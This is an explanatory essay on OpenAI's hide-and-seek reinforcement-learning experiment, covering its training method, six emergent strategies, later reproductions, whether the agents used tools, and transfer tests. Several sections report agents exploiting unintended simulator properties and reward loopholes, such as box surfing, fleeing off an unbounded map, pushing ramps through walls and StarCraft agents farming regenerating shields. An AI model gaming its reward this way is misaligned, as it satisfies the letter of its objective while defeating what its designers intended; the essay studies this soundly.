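When Leibo and colleagues published their hypothesis in March 2019, there was little evidence of learning agents driving one another through a long series of innovations. Six months later, Baker and colleagues reported a good example, in which agents playing hide-and-seek developed six strategies. Five of these involved moving or locking objects.

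### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a world simulated with MuJoCo, the physics software also used for the sumo wrestlers. Two ramps and three to nine boxes lie among randomly placed walls and rooms. The shapes of the boxes and the players' starting positions also change from game to game.

Each agent is a sphere that can move across the floor and turn. It can grab the nearest object and move it around until it lets go, and it can lock an object in place. Both actions work only on objects close in front of the agent. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so hiders can use locked boxes as walls that the seekers can't move.

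Each agent receives the positions and velocities of objects and other agents rather than images, but only for those that are unobstructed and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also receives the time left in the preparation phase and readings from 30 distance sensors pointing in all directions.

The seekers can't move during the preparation phase, which lasts 96 steps and carries no reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Each hider's total therefore ranges from −144, if at least one hider is in view at every one of these steps, to +144, if none ever is.

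Agents also get a reward of −10 for straying too far outside a square 18 metres across. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the floor had no edge in early versions, and hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it for ever.

### The training

Hiders and seekers share one policy network, which receives the agent's team as an input. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the agents went through the same six stages but needed more games.

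The number of objects varies, which is awkward for a neural network that takes a fixed-length input. The policy network first converts each object into a list of numbers, using one set of weights for all boxes and another for all ramps. An attention layer then combines these lists, giving some objects more influence than others depending on the situation. Finally, the network averages the results into one fixed-length summary. The summary leaves out objects the agent can't see, but a memory component carries information from step to step, so the agent can still use what it saw earlier.

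The learning method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change at once. This matters because a batch of games can make an action look better than it is, and a large change based on it could ruin a policy that was working. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one:

ratio = new probability / old probability

If an action turned out better than expected, PPO stops pushing its probability up once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes 1.2. If the action turned out worse, PPO stops pushing its probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8. For example, if a hider grabs a box in a certain situation 10% of the time and grabbing works better than expected, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 12% in that round of training.

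To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, the training program calculates at each step how far events differed from the critic's estimate of future return:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here rₜ is the reward, V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. The score for an action adds up this surprise and later ones, with decreasing weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

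Baker and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.998 and the advantage-estimation parameter λ to 0.95. At this γ, a reward 96 steps away counts for 83% of an immediate one, compared with 38% at the 0.99 that the Capture the Flag agents used. But the advantage estimate discounts the critic's later prediction errors by both γ and λ, so an error 96 steps away has a weight of only about 0.6%. If a hider blocks a doorway early in the preparation phase, most of the credit therefore has to come from the critic, whose estimate should rise as soon as the box is in place.

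To improve these estimates, the critic received the complete state of the game during training, including objects and agents behind walls. It did not choose actions, so the agents played without this hidden information. When the critic received only what the agent could observe, training with the same computing budget never progressed beyond ramp use. This is probably because a seeker dragging a ramp towards a fort can't see who is inside, and a critic with the same view can't easily estimate whether the seeker is about to succeed.

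### Six strategies

The table gives approximate totals since the start of training.

| Stage | Team that found it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Later |

At first, hiders ran away or moved behind whatever was nearby, and seekers learned to chase them. This put pressure on the hiders, because a seeker could see a hider in the open by turning towards it and could follow one that ran behind a wall.

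The hiders responded by building shelters during the preparation phase. They pushed boxes together or against walls, and they had to lock them so that the seekers couldn't drag them away. Seekers couldn't chase hiders who were inside a closed fort, and in one recorded game the hiders built one out of three boxes and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to find a way in. A seeker had to grab a ramp, drag it to the fort, leave it against the wall, run up it and jump over. Most of these steps earn no reward on their own, and a ramp left half a metre short may be no more useful than one never moved. Once seekers could do this reliably, a fort was no longer safe if any ramp in the arena was loose.

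Only about 10 million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their fort. They probably learned this quickly because they could already drag and lock boxes. This shut the seekers out again, and they apparently had no tool that could help them.

Seekers could still climb a locked ramp. After about 270 million more episodes, they learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. This "box surfing" works because an agent can move even when it isn't touching the floor, and a box it is holding moves with it. Unlocked boxes were now a danger to the hiders, as loose ramps had been.

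The hiders responded by locking all the ramps and boxes they could before taking shelter. In one recorded game, they locked everything during the preparation phase, including the three boxes that formed their fort, and the seekers could not get in.

The two strategies that took longest to appear were both attacks. This fits Leibo and colleagues' argument that an agent can respond to a rival most easily when it already does something that partly works. Locking a ramp is similar to locking a box, which hiders already did, but chasing hiders doesn't prepare seekers to climb into a fort. However, the timing is known precisely for only one defence after the first fort, so the difference in speed could also be specific to this game.

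Baker and colleagues also built a simpler version, with one fixed room in a corner, one or two doorways, two boxes and a ramp. It produced the first four stages. Hiders blocked the doorways with the boxes, and seekers used the ramp to climb over the wall. Neither team could lock the ramp, so the hiders learned to pull it into the room before blocking the doorways.

### Division of labour

Baker and colleagues report that the hiders, who had little time for all this work, learned to share it. When building a fort, each hider often brought its own box. During surf defence, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

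These percentages are weaker evidence of cooperation than they may seem, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. The number of locked boxes per hider fell by about 37% in teams of two and 55% in teams of three, perhaps because the supply of boxes was limited or because teammates got in each other's way.

A recording from the simpler game is more convincing evidence of teamwork. While one hider fetched the ramp, the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, and together they sealed the room. Passing the box helped only because of what the first hider did next. But one recording doesn't show how often hiders worked together in this way.

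### Telling the stages apart

Baker and colleagues inferred the stages of training from changes in the agents' behaviour. They plotted the reward for each of three training runs with different random seeds, along with the average across the runs.

A new strategy is sometimes easy to see in a reward curve. *AutoDIME* (2022), which used a slightly modified version of the simpler game, attributes the first sharp rise in the hiders' reward to their barricading themselves in. But the reward measures each team against an opponent that is also learning, so the curve stays flat if both teams improve equally fast.

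The hiders' reward kept falling even after surf defence appeared. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have enough time to lock every box. Someone who looked only at the reward curve would probably conclude that the hiders had found no defence against box surfing.

The researchers therefore also recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved in each game and how many of each were locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. Hiders moved and locked many more boxes during preparation once they began building forts. When seekers started using ramps, ramp movement increased in the main part of the game. Surf defence increased the number of boxes locked during preparation.

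The distance a ramp moves doesn't show its direction, however, so a ramp that a seeker drags to a fort can give the same figure as one that a hider drags away from it. *AutoDIME* avoids this problem by looking at the preparation phase, when seekers can't move. If ramps start moving further in that phase, the hiders must be moving them, which is a sign of ramp defence. Box surfing is harder to detect because it only slightly increased how far boxes moved in the main part of the game, and seekers moving boxes for some other reason could have the same effect.

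In addition to the object counts, Baker and colleagues published snapshots and videos of games from each stage. A recording can show that a seeker rode a box into a fort, but not how often this happened. The evidence for a stage is strongest when a change in the object counts coincides with a recorded strategy that would explain it.

The recordings also contain some evidence that the hiders were not just cycling through the same strategies. Surf defence includes both a fort and locked ramps, so the hiders were still using what they had learned in stages 2 and 4. It is less clear whether late seekers could still beat hiders from earlier stages. Cliff and Miller's method for simulated pursuers, in which late players face saved earlier opponents, could have settled this, but Baker and colleagues report no such games. They do mention Elo ratings, a related method that can show that new agents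 beat old ones, but object that a rating might rise because agents carry out an old strategy better, so it wouldn't show whether they had found a new one.

### The amount of experience needed

With the standard settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence. This took 34 hours, at about 1,080 episodes per second. In the episode counts for the separate stages, ramp defence appears earlier, at about 110 million. Baker and colleagues don't explain the gap. Hiders may have begun to move ramps away at the lower figure and done so consistently by the higher one.

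The policy network was small, with 1.6 million weights, but the batches of experience were very large. Each update used 64,000 ten-step pieces of play. Halving the batch to 32,000 pieces hardly changed how many episodes the agents needed, although training took longer because it required more updates. With 16,000 or 8,000 pieces, the agents never reached ramp defence.

The paper says that these smaller runs "never converged", but OpenAI's web page about the experiment says only that they didn't reach stage 4 in the number of episodes allowed, so they might have reached it with more training. There is still good reason to expect small batches to do badly, because when a useful action is rare, a small batch contains few examples of it, and chance has more influence on whether it appears to help. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is about twice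 as large in a batch of 16,000 as in one of 64,000.

Baker and colleagues also replaced the attention layer with simple averaging, keeping the number of weights about the same. The version with attention needed fewer episodes but slightly more time, because each step took more computation. Seemingly minor changes to the game could matter much more. Agents needed far more experience with fewer long boxes, or when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Reducing the random variation between games cut the number of stages.

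The six strategies depended on the training method as well as on competition and a simple reward. Opponents created the problems, but the agents solved them only with enough data per update, and they got past ramp use only with a critic that had information they lacked. A run that stops at stage 3 may therefore have reached the limits of its training method even though the game allows further strategies.

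### Attempts to reproduce the result

Several groups have since trained agents on hide-and-seek or variants of it. The closest reproduction comes from Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, a study of software for large-scale reinforcement learning. They used the same environment, network and PPO settings as OpenAI, and their agents went through running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. Their system reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle training on this scale.

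Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the preparation phase, so hiders had to search a larger area in the same time. Hiders still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long on the same hardware. The largest runs used more than 15,000 processor cores. The four stages appeared under different software and on a larger map, which is good evidence that they weren't an accident of OpenAI's system. The study is not fully independent, though, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers.

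*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Wu co-wrote, used the simpler one-room version of the game. Agents reached all four stages of that version with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed, because many of their games started in the middle, from situations where they were likely to learn quickly.

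Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of practising situations in a chosen order with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player gets a reward only for winning n rounds in a row. If both players choose at random, this happens once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 games when n is 10. If an agent first practises the last round, then the last two, and so on, the experience it needs grows only in proportion to n. In hide-and-seek, their program chooses the order automatically. It saves situations from earlier games and favours those where the critic's estimates are changing fast or where the estimates for the two sides disagree. During the fort-building stage, it often picked situations where a hider was already next to a box.

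*AutoDIME* reached the same four stages in the one-room game with help from a second learning system, called the teacher, which chose where the boxes and the ramp started. The published progression through all four stages comes from a single training run, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) reproduces less than its title suggests. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out the ramps and gave the rooms windows as well as doors. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to block the openings. Kamal and colleagues also count ramp use as achieved because seekers flew up through the windows, but those seekers used no tool and were not countering a fort.

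Their hiders also got a reward for closing a door or window and practised on four levels of increasing difficulty. Blocking an opening was therefore not emergent in the way that fort building was in OpenAI's game. Hiders that trained without the levels learned only to run away, but they trained for just 3.3 million steps. That is fewer than 14,000 episodes of OpenAI's game, far too few to expect agents to build a fort.

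Kamal and colleagues say that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure is actually 25 million episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps. The difference is thus much larger than they report, but it is weak evidence of how efficient their method is because the rewards and tasks were so different.

A more recent experiment, *AgentGarten* (2026), avoided most of the trial and error. It used one hider and one seeker, both based on a pretrained AI model. The hider arranged the scene, and then the seeker took its turn. Both received images instead of lists of positions and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the agents reviewed their failures and wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders were using panels as shelter by round 4 (within about 20 games), and seekers were using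 a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within about 50 games).

*AgentGarten* warns against comparing this directly with OpenAI's millions of episodes, because a pretrained model already has general knowledge of objects and tools. Its agents mainly had to learn how to carry out a plan in this world. For example, one seeker's first jump from the ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge can reduce the need for training, but it provides little evidence about autocurricula, because an agent that already knows what ramps are for may not need a rival to prompt it to use one.

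None of these projects reports box surfing or surf defence, so the evidence for those two stages still seems to come only from OpenAI's own runs. The amount of training required may be part of the reason, as surfing took more than three times as many episodes as ramp defence. Faster simulation is making this less of an obstacle. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023), Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt the game to run on graphics processors and simulated 1.9 million steps per second on a single one. They put the complete sequence at 115 billion steps, or about 480 million episodes, and estimated that one processor could finish the training in about a day and a half.

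That figure is a projection, not the result of a completed run. It assumes that the strategies would appear after the same number of steps in a simulator with different physics. This assumption is especially risky for box surfing, which depends on exactly how the simulator lets an agent move.

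## Box surfing and other exploits of the simulator

The seekers in OpenAI's game could surf boxes because of the unusual way they move. A person standing on a real crate couldn't do it, because as they pulled its edges forward with their hands, their feet would push it backward about as hard, and the crate would stay more or less in place.

### How an agent rides a box

Packt Hub, in its summary of the experiment, explains that an agent moves by applying a horizontal force to itself. It has no legs or wheels that push against the floor, and the force works just as well when the agent is standing on something else. A box that the agent has grabbed moves with it. If the agent has mass m and the box has mass M, then

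(m + M)a = F − f

F is the force the agent applies to itself, f is the friction between the box and the floor, and a is the acceleration of the agent and box together. If F exceeds f, the box starts to slide with the agent on top, and the agent steers by changing the direction of F. For the person on the crate, F is zero because the forces between the person and the crate cancel.

Agents can't jump because the force that moves them is horizontal. They gain height by pushing themselves up a slope. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. A seeker could still run up a ramp that the hiders had locked at the edge of the play area, but this didn't help when the fort was on the other side of the arena. By stepping from the top of the ramp onto a box, the seeker could stay at that height and ride the box to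 the fort.

According to Quanta Magazine, the hiders responded by locking the boxes as well after about 458 million games, roughly 70 million after surfing appeared. They had needed only 10 million games to counter the seekers' use of ramps, but locking every box is a bigger job than locking two ramps.

Box surfing is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that gains reward through a property of the simulator or rules that the designers did not intend. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, correctly calculated the effect of a force on an agent holding a box. The oversight was in the design of the agents. To rule out surfing, the designers should have made the agents' force depend on contact with the floor. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, as Dharna and colleagues do in their 2026 collection of 26 surprising AI behaviours.

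### Running away and removing the ramps

In early versions, where the floor was endless, the hiders used a much simpler exploit. They ran away backwards, holding a wall between themselves and the seekers. The seekers had to wait out the preparation phase, so they started far behind. They all approached from roughly the same direction, so one wall was enough to block their view. Unless they could move faster than the hiders, they couldn't catch up and look behind it.

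Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way. According to OpenAI's video captions, which Packt Hub reproduces, hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only in rare cases. Both accounts can be right if the hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had.

The researchers fixed the problem by putting walls around the play area and penalizing agents for leaving it. How often the penalty applies matters more than its size. A hider that stays out of sight for the whole game earns 144 points, so a single penalty of 10 would still leave it with 134. If the hider loses 10 points at every step outside, running away is a very bad strategy.

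Hiders learned that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Unlike box surfing, this was a failure of the simulated physics, because one solid object passed through another. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so objects that press against each other can overlap a little. A hard push into a corner probably increased the overlap until the ramp came out on the other side.

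In *AutoDIME*'s version of the one-room game, agents get −10 for leaving the environment and also for taking an object outside it. This penalizes hiders who leave with a shield, as well as hiders who throw out a ramp but stay inside.

According to the captions in Packt Hub, the seekers also learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air. The captions list this with box surfing, endless running and ramp removal as surprising behaviours, but only box surfing became one of the six stages.

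### Boxing in the seekers

Baker and colleagues were also surprised by a strategy that required no strange physics. In a version of the game where the hiders had food to protect, the researchers expected them to build a large fort. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, and put boxes around them.

Penning in the seekers takes much less building than a fort. A pen two metres square in the corner of a room needs only four metres of boxes, because the room's walls form the other two sides. A free-standing fort six metres square needs 24 metres. The pen also protects everything outside it, so the hiders don't have to gather the food in one place.

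The hiders in the food game exploited a gap in the rules, but people could use the same strategy with real boxes if their opponents had to stand still. Most players would consider this cheating because they would understand that the waiting period is meant to give the hiders time to hide. Dharna and colleagues point out that designers often leave such constraints unstated because human players follow them through common sense, while an agent is bound only by the rules the program enforces.

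### Why agents keep finding flaws

Training strengthens actions that earn reward, whether or not the designers had them in mind. It also involves far more games than any human tester could play. Someone who tests the game 100 times will probably miss an accident that happens once in 100,000 games. In 380 million games, the same accident would happen about 3,800 times, giving the agents a chance to learn from it each time.

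Agents can find flaws even when their opponent doesn't learn. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated forward to score against a computer-controlled goalkeeper with fixed behaviour in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. To rule out superhuman tricks, they gave the forward the controls of an ordinary gamepad and let it act only once every five frames.

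All 20 separately trained forwards ended up with one of two methods. Nine took a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven took a backhand shot from the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best solution, so it isn't designed to find the goalkeeper's other weaknesses.

Fuchs and colleagues then trained a series of forwards with a changing reward. Once a forward had settled on a method, later ones got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. With this rule, the forwards found both of the original methods and eight more. The researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the methods matched exploits that human testers had already found. A series of ten forwards took 14 hours to train on one computer.

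An opponent that learns has a similar effect on the rewards, as in the exploration by exploitation that Leibo and colleagues described. Box surfing had been possible since the first game, but seekers had little use for it until the hiders locked the ramps away. Competition helps explain why the seekers learned to surf when they did, and why training kept exposing flaws in the simulator after the first few.

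The comparison is limited because the hockey researchers changed only the reward. The goalkeeper's weaknesses were all there from the start, whereas the hiders' forts and locked ramps also changed what the seekers could do.

Researchers who fix flaws by hand can run into a similar series of exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that controlled small armies in StarCraft II and were rewarded for damaging enemy units. Some enemy units had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this, the agents learned to run out of the area where they could control their units, and the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers then had to change how the boundary worked.

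### What happens when a flaw is removed

While the floor had no boundary, hiders that had learned to run away won every game, whatever the seekers tried. This was a case of disengagement, and adding a boundary let both sides improve again. According to Dharna and colleagues, the successive strategies with boxes and ramps came after this fix.

Ramp removal could have ended the sequence later. Seekers with a box can still use a ramp that hiders have locked at the edge of the play area, but they can't reach one beyond the wall. If the hiders had learned to remove both ramps reliably, the seekers would have had no way to climb onto a box, and box surfing would probably never have developed.

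Box surfing made the sequence longer because the hiders could counter it. If the designers had removed it, for example by letting agents push themselves only when they touched the floor, the hiders would have had no reason to develop surf defence. The game would probably have stopped at four stages, as Baker and colleagues had expected. The hockey experiment suggests that the seekers might have found another flaw, but there may have been no other that could get them into the fort.

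A flaw is therefore most likely to prolong an arms race when it helps one side without making the other side's actions irrelevant. The designers can't easily tell whether a flaw is of this kind until both sides have had time to respond. Ramp use might have looked like a winning strategy for the seekers at 100 million games, and box surfing might have looked like one at 380 million.

### Do exploits count as new behaviour?

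The agents could not have known that surfing was unrealistic, because they had only experienced the simulator. They learned to surf the same way they learned to use ramps. Some less controversial strategies also rely on unrealistic features. Fort-building depends on locking boxes to the floor so that only the team that locked them can release them. Locking seems more natural than surfing mainly because the designers included it on purpose.

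Exploiting an unplanned property can also work in the real world. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit to produce a steady wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need. One of the resulting circuits was instead a working radio receiver, which nobody had designed. It used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

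The case against counting box surfing depends on the experiment's purpose. OpenAI argues that competition is a promising way to produce "human-relevant skills". Neither a person nor a robot could use box surfing, and surf defence protects against a danger that exists only in this simulator. These two of the six stages therefore add nothing to OpenAI's argument, and the first stage, running and chasing, adds little. *AgentGarten* likewise lists only shelters and ramp use as milestones in its comparison with OpenAI's results.

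Researchers outside OpenAI were divided about the experiment. Danny Lange of the game software company Unity told Quanta Magazine that the tool use was impressive and wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss AI company Nnaisense was sceptical that the work was useful and saw no groundbreaking methods in it, given what agents had already done in Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint, then at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems. Box surfing is a clear example of fitting a niche, since it depends on a detail of one simulator.

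Baker, who led the project, told Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that box surfing probably surprised the team most. Doyle (2019) reports in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* that Baker thought unexpected behaviour could become a safety problem in more complex environments, but hoped that AI might also solve problems for which people can't imagine a solution.

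Both sides of the dispute over novelty are right about different claims. Box surfing is good evidence that competition can lead agents to behaviour that their designers neither planned nor foresaw. It is better evidence of this than ramp use, because the designers supplied the ramps and expected the seekers to learn to use them. But it is not evidence that the behaviour will be useful elsewhere, and counting six strategies overstates how many human-relevant ones the game produced. The pen in the food-protection game is better evidence on both points, because it surprised the designers and would also work with real boxes.

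Competition can also produce skills that work outside the simulator. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained simulated drones to race each other with a reward for winning. The drones learned to fly close to their physical limits and to overtake and block opponents. On real drones, these policies worked more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the course, although both kinds were trained in the same simulator with the same random variations. The comparison changed the reward as well as adding an opponent, so either could explain the difference. Still, a policy that relied heavily on a simulator flaw like the one behind box surfing would have failed on a real drone.

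## Whether the hide-and-seek agents used tools

Baker and colleagues put "tool use" in their paper's title. The closest they come to defining it is describing agents that "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". A rabbit digging a burrow with its paws does that too, without using a tool. Biologists have stricter definitions, developed for cases such as crows with hooks and chimpanzees with stones, and these classify forts, ramps and surfed boxes differently.

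### Definitions from animal behaviour

*Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) cites a comparison of the leading definitions of tool use that found no criterion common to all of them. Most do involve a user acting on a target by means of another object. A climber who grips a knob of rock isn't using a tool, because only the climber and the rock are involved.

Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition of tool use was standard for decades. Under it, an animal uses a tool if it employs an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another animal or itself more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and be responsible for orienting it properly. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised the definition in 2011 to include attached objects that the animal can still manipulate. They put a structure made of several linked objects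 in a separate category, construction, if the animal doesn't hold or manipulate the whole structure once it is finished.

St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, object that "condition" is too vague, since a chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has changed its own condition. Their definition, published in a journal in 2008, requires control over a freely manipulable object. The user must aim either to change a target physically through a dynamic interaction, such as pounding or probing, or to affect the flow of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick. Putting an object somewhere and leaving it there is not enough. St. Amant later wrote on Oxford University Press's blog that the 2011 definition had superseded theirs.

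Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed a narrower concept, "tooling", in 2018. They explain in *Folk Physics in the Twenty-first Century* (2020) that the animal must grasp an object, so that body and object move as one system, and deliberately use it to produce a mechanical effect on a target. Throwing a stone is not tooling, because the animal lets go before the stone hits anything. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (2021) recommends the narrower concept because the behaviours covered by the broad definitions may have little in common.

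### Four cases from the game

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions and from how their authors classify similar behaviour in animals.

| Behaviour | Beck, as revised in 2011 | St. Amant and Horton | Tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hider wedges a box in a doorway | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Seeker drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it | Yes | No | No |
| Hider drags a ramp away and locks it | No | No | No |
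| Seeker surfs a box to a fort | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The box in the doorway qualifies as a tool under the 2011 definition if an animal's "condition" includes what it can see, which Shumaker and colleagues allow. A fort made of several boxes might instead count as construction, although the hiders lock the boxes to the floor and not to one another. St. Amant and Horton count an orangutan that hides behind a broken-off branch as a tool user, but they assume it is holding the branch, whereas a hider lets go of its box. The hiders that ran away behind a wall they were carrying have a better claim under St. Amant and Horton's definition, although their strategy was cruder.

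The ramp closely resembles the box in Wolfgang Köhler's account of a chimpanzee called Sultan. A banana hung out of Sultan's reach. He tried jumping, then moved a box around with no obvious purpose, and eventually put it under the banana and stood on it. Beck's definition covers carrying a box and climbing on it, and he extended it to stacking several. St. Amant and Horton exclude stacking because it consists of placing and climbing, neither of which is tool use by itself. They also ask what the target is. If it is the chimpanzee, whose height has changed, animals that build mounds to stand on would be tool users too.

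This reasoning excludes the ramp, but it would also exclude a ladder, which people set against a wall and then climb. Most people would call a ladder a tool, so Beck's definition seems better in this case.

A hider that locks a ramp away deprives the seekers of a tool, but it acts directly on the ramp and then does nothing with it. Counting this as tool use would mean treating "having no ramp" as a changed condition of the seekers, which is the same problem as with the chimpanzee's hat. If a seeker later climbs the locked ramp to get onto a box, the ramp isn't the seeker's tool either, because the seeker can't move it. It is more like the climber's knob of rock.

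Box surfing comes closest to satisfying every definition of tool use. The seeker holds and steers the box throughout, moves with it as one system, and uses it to change its own position. It counts as tooling only if the seeker itself can be the target, which Fragaszy and Mangalam allow in cases such as a toddler brushing its own hair. Whether a trained network does anything "deliberately" is harder to settle.

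An exploit that no person could copy is more clearly tool use than the forts and ramps are. The disagreement is mostly about whether the user has to keep hold of the object. Dani and Ramsey suggest keeping the broad category and dividing it by whether the user holds or releases the tool, and by whether the tool works mechanically or by changing the flow of information. In their scheme, the climbed ramp is a released tool with a mechanical effect. That description seems reasonable, and "tool use" in Baker and colleagues' title is a fair label in this broad sense.

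### Making tools and understanding them

The agents' "tool use" did not include making tools, which *Looking for Intoolligence* (2018) treats as a cognitive step independent of using them. The agents could move, grab and lock ready-made boxes and ramps, but they could not cut, bend or join them. The game therefore had no actions for toolmaking of the kind a crow does when it makes a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube.

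Using a tool also doesn't show that the user understands why it works. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli tested this by letting chimpanzees choose between two rakes on a table, each with food in front of it. On one side, the food would fall into a gap in the table and out of reach when pulled. The chimpanzees could rake in food, but they did not reliably choose the side without the gap. Povinelli concluded that they don't reason about causes as humans do. Fragaszy and Mangalam point out that he had widened the rakes so that the animals couldn't feel the gap, and suggest that chimpanzees learn about surfaces partly by touch.

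Studies of other animals give similar reasons for caution. Two days after his second success with one box, Sultan could not reach the banana when the ceiling was higher, though he had two boxes and two sticks. Only some woodpecker finches use tools in the wild, and in an experiment that Dani and Ramsey describe, the tool users were no better than the others at problems involving physical objects.

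Researchers can test learning agents in a similar way. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* turns a classic animal experiment into simple simulated tasks where an agent has to use a tool to solve variations of one problem. Baker and colleagues ran a milder test, putting trained agents into games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met before. With three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, so they had not just memorised a routine for disposing of two ramps.

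But the extra ramps worked just like the old ones. A test closer to Povinelli's would include a ramp too low to reach the top of a wall. Hiders that understood ramps might leave it alone, whereas hiders that had only learned to remove ramp-shaped objects would lock it away too.

### Five tests of transfer

In their main test, Baker and colleagues checked whether hide-and-seek helped agents learn other tasks. After hide-and-seek training ended, they trained the agents further on five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of object and the same actions. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to untrained networks and to agents previously trained with a reward for novelty.

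| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
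| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower to learn |

Unlike in the other tests, the agent in the object counting test couldn't move, and its network stayed fixed while a separate classifier learned to predict the answer from the network's memory. The test therefore measured what information the network already stored.

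The last result most weakens the case that the agents used tools. The hiders had spent most of their training surrounding things with boxes, and the reward in this task was similar, since it depended on how many of 100 lines of sight from the edges of the room reached the cylinder. Yet the hiders had no advantage over a network trained from scratch.

The test conditions may partly explain the poor result. The test took place in an empty room, whereas hiders often used existing walls, and the agent had to enclose an object instead of itself. Before each task, Baker and colleagues reset the final layer of the network to random values. This probably erased part of the link between what the agent noticed and what it did, which would make skills harder to carry over than general information about the scene.

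The researchers repeated the tests with agents saved from each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On counting, agents from the running-and-chasing stage did much better than any others, and later agents lost the ability. On the two tasks that involved arranging boxes, the stage made little difference, and agents that had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps did about as well as those that had.

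This helps explain the success with blueprints. If agents from the first stage did about as well, most of the benefit can't have come from building forts. It more likely came from skills every agent needs in this simulator, such as moving accurately and keeping track of where objects are.

Baker and colleagues give a similar explanation. They think the agents reused features, meaning the network's internal descriptions of a scene, but could not reuse skills because these were "entangled". A hider's ability to position a box might depend on the same weights as its response to approaching seekers or to the time left for preparation. Training on a new task would then disturb all of them together. In its own account of the work, OpenAI says the agents have a latent skill for moving objects precisely, but acknowledges that a small amount of further training isn't enough for them to use it elsewhere.

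A harsher reading is that the agents never learned a general building skill that could be disentangled, only habits that worked in one game. The results in the table fit both readings. A better way to adapt the same networks would distinguish between them, because a general building skill should then show up quickly only if the agents had already learned it. Until someone finds one, the harsher reading has the advantage that it requires fewer assumptions.

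"Habit" can suggest something too rigid, though, because the hiders coped with random walls, differently shaped boxes and unfamiliar numbers of objects. They could build shelters flexibly in hide-and-seek, but nothing in Baker and colleagues' tests suggests that this ability was useful outside the game. The Capture the Flag agents transferred their skills better, since they could collect flags without opponents, but that task was much closer to their original game.

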